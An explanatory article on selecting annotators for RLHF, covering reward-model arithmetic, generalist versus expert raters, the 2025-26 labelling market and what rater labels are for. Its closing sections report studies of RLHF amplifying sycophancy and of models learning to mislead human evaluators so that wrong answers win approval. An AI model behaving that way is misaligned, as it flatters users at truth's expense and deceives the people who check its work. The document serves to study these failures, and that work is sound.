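# Choosing raters for RLHF: general crowds, domain experts and the preference models they produce

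## How preference labels become a reward model, and who gives them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an answer good but a person can usually tell which of two is better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. The developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions, collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Developers now also use a newer technique that rewards a model for answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and they use RLHF mostly for style, tone and other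 qualities that no program can check.

The reward model learns what counts as a better answer from the choices of a group of people called the annotator pool. Some are general raters, whom a developer hires without requiring a qualification in the subject of the prompts. Others are domain experts, who have a degree, a licence or work experience in that subject. An hour of an expert's time can cost more than twenty times as much as an hour of a general rater's.

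### One preference pair, from prompt to policy

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe alongside blood-pressure tablets. The model in training writes two answers. Answer A contains a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these medicines, harm the kidneys, and it ends with advice to ask a pharmacist. Answer B is shorter and friendlier, and amounts to "don't worry". A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair.

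Raters can often express more than a choice between two answers. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-level scale without ties that some early projects used. For training, though, those projects kept only which answer won. A pharmacist who is alarmed by answer B and a layperson who slightly prefers answer A therefore produce the same label. Lambert also points out that a pair is usable even if both answers are wrong, because the winner only has to be better than the other answer. The pairs work best when the answers come from the current family of models, because models differ in how they write. A developer who releases new models therefore has to keep collecting new labels from raters.

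The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score *r*. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Turned round, the formula gives the score gap that matches any split among raters: r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 60 raters in 100 choose the cautious answer about ibuprofen, the gap is ln(60/40), or 0.41. If 90 pharmacists in 100 choose it, the gap is ln(90/10), or 2.20. (The two splits are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

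Training starts from scores that mean little and corrects them pair by pair. For each pair the developer computes a loss, a number that is large when the reward model gave the rater's actual choice a low probability:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when both answers have the same score. It falls to 0.11 when the answer the rater chose scores 2.20 higher than the other, and rises to 2.30 when it scores 2.20 lower. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all pairs. If 60 of 100 labels favour A, the average loss over those labels is lowest when A scores 0.41 higher. In practice a pair may have only one label, and the reward model learns the split from many similar prompts judged by different people, so the gap depends on the mix of people across those prompts.

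A 60/40 split can arise in different ways. Every rater may be slightly unsure. Sixty per cent of raters may be certain that one response is better, and 40 per cent certain that the other is. Or there may be a correct answer that raters recognise only 60 per cent of the time, so their label accuracy is 60 per cent. The formula gives 0.41 in all three cases. More labels from the same people make that estimate more precise but don't help distinguish the cases.

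In the last step, the developer trains the policy, the language model that users will interact with, to earn a high average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty is there because the reward signal is, as Lambert puts it, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy trained to maximize it without restraint ends up exploiting its errors. If training reached its mathematical optimum, the policy's odds of writing A rather than B would be the starting model's odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the weight of the penalty.

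| Raters choosing A / B | Score gap | Lowest average loss | Factor on the odds of A, at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| 75 / 25 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 9 |
| 90 / 10 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 81 |

A lighter penalty amplifies the majority's preference more. At β = 0.1, the 60/40 split multiplies the odds of the majority's preferred answer by about 58, so an answer favored by a modest majority of annotators can become the one nearly every user receives.

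Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same preference pairs but trains no separate reward model. To score an answer, it divides the policy's probability of writing that answer by the starting model's, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by β. It then puts the two answers' scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy to reduce the loss.

### Kinds of rater

General raters, or crowd raters, come from online work platforms and judge answers as an ordinary reader would. A screened contractor is a general rater who has passed a selection test, such as a test of writing or of agreement with the developer's own labels. OpenAI chose its raters this way for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Such tests select raters who are careful and interpret the instructions the same way, but not raters who know a specialist field such as pharmacology.

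Domain experts bring subject knowledge only when the prompt matches their credentials. A cardiologist who compares two answers about tax is a highly paid general rater for that pair. Job titles in this market are a poor guide to whether a rater is a generalist or an expert. Mercor, a company that supplies raters to AI laboratories, has a listing titled *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* that offers $50 to $60 an hour. It asks for current or recent master's study, or a bachelor's degree from "a prestigious institution" with two to three years' experience. These are general raters by the definition here, though they are hardly a cross-section of the public.

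The developer's own staff also label. They know best what the instructions mean, so they are the natural people to set the correct answers to test items, but they are few and share an employer's outlook. Users give preferences without pay. Lambert describes ChatGPT showing a user two completions to choose between, and a research demo from the Allen Institute for AI with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. He also describes Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models and may declare a tie. Users ask about things they want to know, but nobody has trained them or checked their labels. Developers can also use AI judges, which are language models prompted to pick the better answer in a rater's place.

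### Measuring agreement

When two people label the same pairs, the simplest check is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which they chose the same answer. A shared habit can inflate this number, because two people who nearly always pick the longer answer will often agree regardless of what the answers contain. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

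Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer. One rater picks the longer answer 80 times and the other 70 times. Both pick the longer answer in 60 pairs and the shorter in 10, so their raw agreement is 70 per cent. If they chose independently at the same rates, their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, or 62 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21.

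Kappa depends on how the developer codes the labels. If the developer shuffles which answer appears on the left and records only "left" or "right", each rater uses each label about half the time, chance agreement drops to 0.50, and the same choices yield a kappa of 0.40. A kappa reported on shuffled pairs can therefore include agreement that comes from a shared preference for longer answers. Neither raw agreement nor kappa measures label accuracy. Two raters who make independent errors and are each right about 82 per cent of the time will agree on 70 per cent of pairs, but two raters who share a misconception can agree just as often while being right far less often.

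### The market for specialists in 2025 and 2026

Much of the money in the trade has moved towards people with credentials. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026; roughly "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese feature on the workers who train AI models, explains why. Chatbots that learned from general grading became good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, since a program can test whether code runs. No such test exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their field looks like.

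xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the change abruptly. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 generalist "AI tutors", a third of its 1,500-strong annotation team, according to a Business Insider report relayed in NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*. The Information also reported 500 layoffs and a turn towards people with deep experience in coding, finance and medicine. The hiring half of the story has firmer support, because xAI announced it publicly: Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reproduces a post of 13 September in which the company promised to enlarge its specialist team tenfold at once. xAI named no starting figure, so nobody outside can turn "tenfold" into a headcount.

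xAI spent the first months of 2026 recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians to train Grok, but had stopped hiring such specialists by June, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). A few days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the remaining team included "hundreds of experts".

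xAI is unusual in employing its raters. Its rivals, Bloomberg notes, typically rely on contractors from outside firms. Lambert sketches how such a purchase works: a smaller contract, of about $500,000, might run for six weeks with a delivery each week, and the buyer should expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

The best-documented supplier is Mercor, which three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform. Its most widely repeated figures come from a Financial Times profile, which the news aggregator Ben's Bites credits to Bethan Staton. According to Infobae's summary of the profile, Mercor was paying about $2 million a day to some 30,000 specialists, at an average above $95 an hour and up to $375 in fields such as radiology. Fortune (2026) found the same daily total on Mercor's website in January 2026, but a lower hourly average of $86.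 *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, put the daily total at more than $4 million by August, again for 30,000 contractors.

The payments are too small for everyone in those headcounts to be working full time. Two million dollars a day among 30,000 people is $67 each, or about 42 minutes' work at $95 an hour. At that rate, the whole network did the work of roughly 2,600 people on eight-hour days. This is consistent with a survey that Oxford Economics carried out for Scale AI, another supplier. Infobae reports from it that 94 per cent of the people who train AI combine it with other work or study. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS, has since relayed a claim by Mercor's chief executive that the network has more than 100,000 experts, while 凤凰网 reports the company's figure of about 30,000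 people working in a given week.

Pay varies widely with credential and country. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, Bloomberg found recruiters offering $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys and $170 to condensed-matter physicists. Dagens PS reports that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors, while simple tasks across the industry pay $12 to $25. The widest of these gaps, a 24-fold difference between maximum rates, is on Scale AI's platform Outlier. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, found Outlier advertising up to $180 an hour for physicians in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines.

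Advertised rates are an unreliable basis for a budget. Reporters for the Pulitzer Center collected thousands of postings from the platform Mindrift and concluded that the postings came with no guarantee of work and helped the company win contracts from large technology firms. A communications specialist who spoke to Bianet went from twenty paid hours a week to three in her last two weeks, after the client cut the time for each task and the project's workforce tripled.

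Much of this spending pays specialists to write prompts, model answers and rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) rather than to produce preference pairs. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes one project in which at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering advanced questions that took about two hours each, or about $200 an answer. OpenAI used the results to teach its models how to handle similar questions. General raters still have a large place in the market. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30 per cent of participants on Prolific, a British platform for this kind of work.

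### What the laboratories keep private

All these numbers except xAI's describe suppliers. They don't show how many people label for a given laboratory, what share of those people are experts, or how many of their labels are used to train a reward model. Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it; the largest recent public datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. The proportion of human to AI labels used for the latest models is also unknown.

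Contracts explain some of the silence. Lambert writes that suppliers' default terms often forbid buyers to publish what they make with the data. He adds that some suppliers have advertised customers they never worked for, so client lists are weak evidence too. The raters themselves may know very little. A copywriter on a Mercor project with several hundred others told the 凤凰网 reporter that her managers called the laboratory only "the client" and never told her what the project was for. The project ended within days of her joining.

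## Deciding what the raters' judgements are for

Suppose the pharmacist and the layperson from the ibuprofen example pick different answers. The developer must decide what the labels are for before deciding whose to trust. If the labels are meant to show which answer is medically sound, the pharmacist's counts for more. If they are meant to show which answer ordinary users would rather read, the pharmacist is only one reader, and an atypical one. If the developer wants the model to follow company policy, both raters may be wrong.

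### Extension, evidence and authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three purposes that a rater's judgement can serve. The purposes differ in how much reason a developer has to change the model when a rater disagrees with its designers.

Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. If this is their purpose, a good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they think is wrong. OpenAI described its work on InstructGPT as aligning a model to the preferences of its own researchers.

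Raters' labels can also be evidence, giving designers a reason to believe something that it would be irrational to ignore. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or about what a community believes or prefers, such as whether people there find a word offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 rater pool in this category because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

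Finally, raters can exercise authority as representatives of the public. On this view, their decision gives the developer a reason to act whether or not it is correct, just as a vote in parliament binds people who think the result is a mistake. A group of raters can have this authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to it, though Coyne does not claim that a lone paid rater has it. If the developer stays free to discard the result, labels from a representative sample are only evidence about preferences, as in an opinion poll.

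Coyne argues that raters could have authority over a company even though it hires, instructs and pays them, just as independent agencies supervise the governments that set them up. The developer would choose the questions and then leave the raters to judge independently. The comparison holds only if the developer does not interfere, because a rater who loses work for disagreeing with the company is in a much weaker position than a regulator.

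| Purpose of the labels | Whom to recruit | Sample wording | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would; remove those who diverge too far | "Which best fits company policy?" | Designers' own labels on gold items; agreement between raters | Majority |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | Majority |
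| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Whatever rule is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

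Agreement between raters is a sensible check when there is one answer for them to reach, whether a fact or the designers' view, but not when the pool represents a divided public, because low agreement may then be accurate. In that case, a developer can check whether each rater answers consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating questions in later sessions and different words, because people often answer without having an opinion. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several issues many people's answers months apart were close to random.

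The purpose also determines what to do when raters split 60/40. If the labels are evidence about a fact, a majority vote helps find the right answer as long as raters err independently and are right more often than not. Three raters who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 78 per cent of the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the figure drops to 35 per cent, so a vote among people who don't know the subject can be worse than a single label from one of them. If the labels are evidence about preferences, the split shows how those preferences are divided, and a majority label discards the 40 per cent.

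### Purposes that conflict within one pool

Coyne calls a mix of authority and extension inconsistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer recruits 100 people who represent the public and asks whether a model should discuss a contested political question. Sixty say yes and 40 say no. The developer then compares the raters' answers with its own labels, which are yes, and removes half of the 40 who disagreed. The remaining labels split 60 to 20. At β = 0.5, this raises the factor on the odds of the majority's answer from 2.25 to 9. The developer can still say that it recruited a representative pool. Coyne calls such a mismatch between description and process misattribution. He worries that responsibility for harm then seems to pass partly to the raters, although the developer has kept control.

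Filtering raters can also change the result when the filter ignores the designers' opinions. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people who answer at random is defensible even in a representative pool, but with changes of that size the developer should check whether the remaining pool is still representative.

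Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since a rater cannot follow both company policy and their own knowledge where the two differ. The exception is a developer whose policy is to get the facts right, which should hire people who know the subject rather than people who think like its staff. Authority and evidence are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison with juries from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to reach the correct one and because the court picks jurors at random.

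### How much a vague instruction leaves open

A developer can mix purposes without noticing, by writing an instruction that fits all of them. Raters told to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", as in InstructGPT's instructions, cannot tell whether to apply company policy, their own standards or their community's. Coyne calls the result fragmentation, because raters end up answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take even the word "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may apply their own reading consistently, so repeating questions will not expose the problem. The developer has to ask raters how they understood the word, and then rewrite the instruction.

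Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure this latitude, which they call discretion. They took 21 written principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had the language model GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair better followed each principle. If some principles favour one answer and none favours the other, the principles determine the choice, but if they conflict, the rater has to decide which to follow. For instance, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply to a patient, while "See a doctor" better follows the principle of referring people to experts. Principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 per cent of pairs in two public safety datasets. In those pairs in Anthropic's dataset, raters most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and gave low priority to being helpful and protecting free speech,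 though no principle prevailed every time.

Raters also chose against the principles when the principles agreed, in 28.9 per cent of such pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because the raters were not working from this list and GPT-4o may have misread some of the pairs. But the figures give an idea of how often labels can depart from a plausible written policy when raters have to supply their own.

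### One answer about a dose

Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into dimensions and giving each one the raters and instructions that suit its purpose. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol syrup to give a feverish four-year-old. Answer A gives a dose in milligrams for the child's weight, with a warning that syrups come in different strengths, and leaves the parent to work out the volume. Answer B is warm and confident, and gives a number of millilitres without mentioning strength.

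Whether the dose is correct is a question of fact, and Coyne uses medication dosage as an example of a factual question on which designers know no better than their raters. Pharmacists or children's nurses should judge it. The instruction should ask whether a parent who followed the answer could give too much, and the developer can check the labels against published dosing tables. Lay raters are a poor choice here, partly because answer B is worded so confidently. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) checked answers carefully themselves and compared their findings with crowdworkers' error reports. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers.

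Clarity is also a question of fact, but one about readers, so the people with first-hand knowledge are parents without medical training. A pharmacist already knows what the answer means and can easily overlook wording that a newcomer would misread. The developer can show parents the answer and a bottle and ask how much they would pour, rather than asking whether the answer is clear. The sample should include people who find reading difficult, since they are among the most likely to get the amount wrong.

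Coyne favours extension for tone, because no tone is objectively correct and the developer has a right to decide how its product's answers sound. Staff can write a style guide and train general raters to apply it. But if the developer wants to know whether worried parents find answer B reassuring or flippant, it needs evidence about preferences from a sample of parents.

The hardest decision to assign is whether to answer at all. Coyne assigns refusals on political controversies to authority, even where there is a fact of the matter, because refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy. A dose question is less political, and part of it is factual. Doctors and poison-centre staff can estimate how often an answer would lead to an overdose, and how often a refusal would leave a child untreated or send the parent to a worse source. But how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other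 is not a medical question, and reasonable people will differ. A representative panel could decide it for a whole class of questions, using those estimates. The developer could also decide for itself, but it should then not present the policy as the public's choice. Coyne notes that extension keeps responsibility with the developer, and a company that may be liable for an overdose has reason to want to make the final decision.

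### Whether separate judgements are worth the cost

Using three raters for each of the four dimensions takes twelve judgements per pair, compared with three if three raters each give a single overall label. The developer also has to recruit, instruct and check several groups of raters. It can save some of this work because pharmacists don't have to spend time on tone, and a panel can settle a refusal policy once instead of pair by pair.

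The direct evidence that splitting helps is thin. Coyne cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compares two versions of a model trained on the same 60,908 pairs. The first used overall scores, and the second used the average of separate scores for different aspects of each answer. The second version averaged 61.0 across benchmarks, against 60.3 for the first. It scored 2.1 points higher on reasoning and 0.6 lower on coding. The dataset is synthetic, with scores from an AI judge, so the experiment cannot show what happens when pharmacists judge one aspect and parents another.

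A better reason to use separate people is that when one person fills in four boxes, the four labels may partly repeat a single overall impression. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet raters reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

A list of dimensions can also leave out things that people value but cannot easily put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built models to predict which texts editors, reviewers and readers had favoured. One model used only scores on written criteria and automatic checks, and a fuller model also used the text. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, the first model captured at least 85 per cent of what the fuller model could predict.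 In humour, creative writing and peer review, it captured 61 to 85 per cent. These percentages may not carry over to chatbot answers, because the texts were professional and creative work. Still, a checklist probably misses little in an answer about a drug dose and more in a short story, so a developer would do well to collect an overall label for stories too.

### Who weighs the dimensions

The reward model has to produce a single score, so someone has to combine the dimensions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of pharmacists prefer answer A for correctness, 75 per cent of parents prefer B for clarity, and 60 per cent of raters prefer B for tone. The score gaps in favour of A are 2.20, −1.10 and −0.41. With equal weights they add up to 0.69, and A wins with a probability of 67 per cent. If the developer halves the weight on correctness, the total becomes −0.41 and B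 wins with a probability of 60 per cent. Training then favours the answer that could cause an overdose, even though the pharmacists' judgements are unchanged.

Equal weights sometimes work well. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study on training an automatic judge of speech, an equal-weight sum of raters' votes on five dimensions predicted their overall choice in 93.0 per cent of English–Japanese comparisons, and a formula with a separate weight for each dimension did no better. The equal-weight sum was right in 82.6 per cent of English–Spanish comparisons, where raters agreed less. Equal weights are less suitable when an answer gives a wrong dose, because that error makes the answer's other qualities irrelevant.

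Coyne replies that every method has the weighting problem, since one overall label already contains a hidden weighting, and the evidence supports him. Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters mark errors and another give overall scores, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena with an AI judge's labels for individual traits, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Structured formatting scored 0.17, length 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. These are correlations, and voters may not have wanted length for its own sake, but a reward model trained on the votes would learn to reward it.

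The reply shows that splitting does not create the weighting problem, but it does not settle which weights a developer should use. Coyne says that this is itself a question for extension, evidence or authority, but someone must choose among those, and in practice that will be the developer. A rater giving an overall label can also treat a dosing error as decisive when it is dangerous and as minor when it is harmless, and fixed weights lose that flexibility. For the paracetamol question, a threshold would work better than a weighted sum. The developer would discard any answer that the pharmacists consider unsafe and rank the rest on clarity and tone, but would still have to decide how many pharmacists must object before an answer is discarded.

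## What general raters contribute and what they miss

After pharmacists discard the unsafe answers about paracetamol, the ranking of the rest depends on how parents read them. General raters are usually the right people to judge this, because most of them are also new to the subject. They can tell when an answer is condescending or takes too long to give the dose.

### What ordinary readers see

Crowdworkers are reliable judges of faults they can find without research. Hosking and colleagues hired native English speakers with perfect approval records on Prolific to mark ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. Raters agreed closely on whether an answer refused a reasonable request, scoring 0.94 on Gwet's AC1. Like kappa, this measure allows for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1. Their agreement on factual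 errors was lower, at 0.64. The raters were also paying attention. When one answer in a pair belonged to a different prompt, they scored it lower more than 97 per cent of the time.

Readers' taste in presentation is also useful. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged notes on ableist language written by a human annotator and by an AI system. They agreed with both about equally sentence by sentence, but overall they preferred the AI's notes for their style and structure. When two answers are equally sound, raters should prefer the better-organised one. This preference becomes a problem when the better-organised answer is wrong and the rater cannot tell.

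A large pool can also cover more dialects, trades and family situations than a small panel. If 2 per cent of a population speaks a dialect, a random group of ten has an 18 per cent chance of including a speaker, and a group of 200 has a 98 per cent chance. But measurements of how this extra breadth affects a reward model are hard to find. Real pools are not random samples, and a dialect speaker helps only if the developer shows them prompts in that dialect.

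Ghafouri and colleagues' advice to repeat questions also applies to comparisons of chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) brought ten participants back after three days to repeat 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68.0 per cent of the time. They did so 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. As a rough model, if each choice matches a settled preference 80 per cent of the time, two choices by the same person agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so do the choices of two people with identical tastes. Some disagreement within a crowd is therefore only noise. The sample is small, but the result is a reason to record how strong each preference is, even if training uses only the winner.

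Reading behaviour can also help identify doubtful labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two answers at least twice was more common among those who disagreed. A developer who logs this behaviour could collect extra labels for the pairs that left raters undecided.

### Users as raters

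A paid rater has to guess what the user wanted. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) asked outsiders to rate conversations "as if they were the users". The study also collected the participants' own ratings, because it was unclear which set better reflects what users prefer.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts, since prompts now range over subjects that hired raters may not know. The difficulty is quality control. Users have no incentive to choose carefully, and a platform cannot slip gold items into questions that users write themselves. Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random will pick it half the time:

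P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

μ is how often the stronger model gives the better answer, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full care. With μ = 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons on average, a half-attentive one in 31, and a random clicker in 25. Each count can vary by three or four by chance, so one user's record gives only a rough estimate of η. The method therefore pools data from all users. It starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies among them and uses that guess to estimate each user's attentiveness. It then revises the guess and repeats the process until the estimates stop changing.

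Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, removing the least attentive fifth of users before training a model by DPO. On one set of prompts, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version from 63 to 67 per cent, or from 58 to 64 per cent under a different assumption about how attentiveness varies. On another set, the gains were six points and one point respectively. Filtering brought no gain when both answers came from the same model, as the formula predicts. The experiment shows that the filter can work, but it is weak evidence about real users, because a reward model supplied every attentive user's choice.

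The filter can also remove careful users. A careful user for whom the stronger model is better only 60 per cent of the time will pick it 60 per cent of the time. So will a user for whom it is always better but who pays attention one time in five and chooses at random otherwise. Cai and Li avoid this ambiguity by assuming that μ is known and the same for everyone. In a real pool, someone who writes in a dialect that the stronger model handles badly could look careless, and removing such people would reduce the breadth that made users attractive as raters. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users first. Even attentive users may misjudge answers, since people often ask a question because they don't know the answer.

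### From a rater's shortcut to a model's habit

When general raters cannot check a claim, they tend to make the same mistake of judging it by features that often accompany good answers, such as length, tidy formatting or a confident tone. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with these features, so the policy learns to produce them.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers miss more factual errors in assertive answers. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and collected ratings of 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the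 researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68. Good answers may simply sound more confident, so this does not prove that tone raised the scores. The error counts are better evidence, although the researchers' own labels served as the standard.

If the winning answers are usually longer or more confident, a reward model trained on such choices can predict the winner from length and confidence, which are easier to detect than truth. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 commonly used preference datasets. Some of this preference is legitimate, since a longer answer may contain more that the reader needs. Lambert adds that the beginning of an answer influences raters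 disproportionately. He considers length and formatting habits easier to correct in training than sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth. A program can measure length by counting words, but it can't recognise agreement with a false belief without information showing that the belief is false.

Policy training then amplifies the raters' preference, as it did with the 60/40 split over ibuprofen. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse this mathematically for prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. As an invented example, suppose the starting model agrees with the user 20 per cent of the time and corrects them otherwise, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55 per cent of pairs. The preference model then scores the agreeing answer higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. At β = 0.5, training multiplies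 the odds of agreeing by 1.49, and the policy agrees 27 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the factor is 7.4, and the policy agrees 65 per cent of the time. A starting model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would reach just 7 per cent even at β = 0.1, because training multiplies the starting odds.

Raters can favour agreement in most pairs without making the reward model favour it, because the model's preference under light training depends on the average score gap. A few falsehoods that nearly every rater recognises can therefore outweigh many that raters mildly like. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, and reject it 99 to 1 in the tenth. The gaps are 0.41 and −4.60, which average −0.09 across the ten pairs, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

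Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. As the number of replies to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the rest.

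Public preference data favors validating answers less strongly than these results might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Preferred answers were only somewhat more validating than rejected ones, and ties were common. The largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This preference also varied with the subject and how the labels were collected, so a developer should measure it in its own data.

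Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. A supportive answer may feel kinder, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they have not tested this. If they are right, users have a serious weakness as raters because, although they know best what they meant to ask, they are also the people most likely to hold the misconception in the question.

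The same paper derives a correction for prompts that contain a false belief. The developer subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop the policy from agreeing more often than the starting model did. In the example above, that amount is 0.20. Someone still has to identify the false beliefs, which general raters often can't do in medicine or law.

### Approval without correctness

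In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it. Each task had 250 questions. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

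RLHF barely improved the answers, but approval rose. The last column below covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions; people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
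| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

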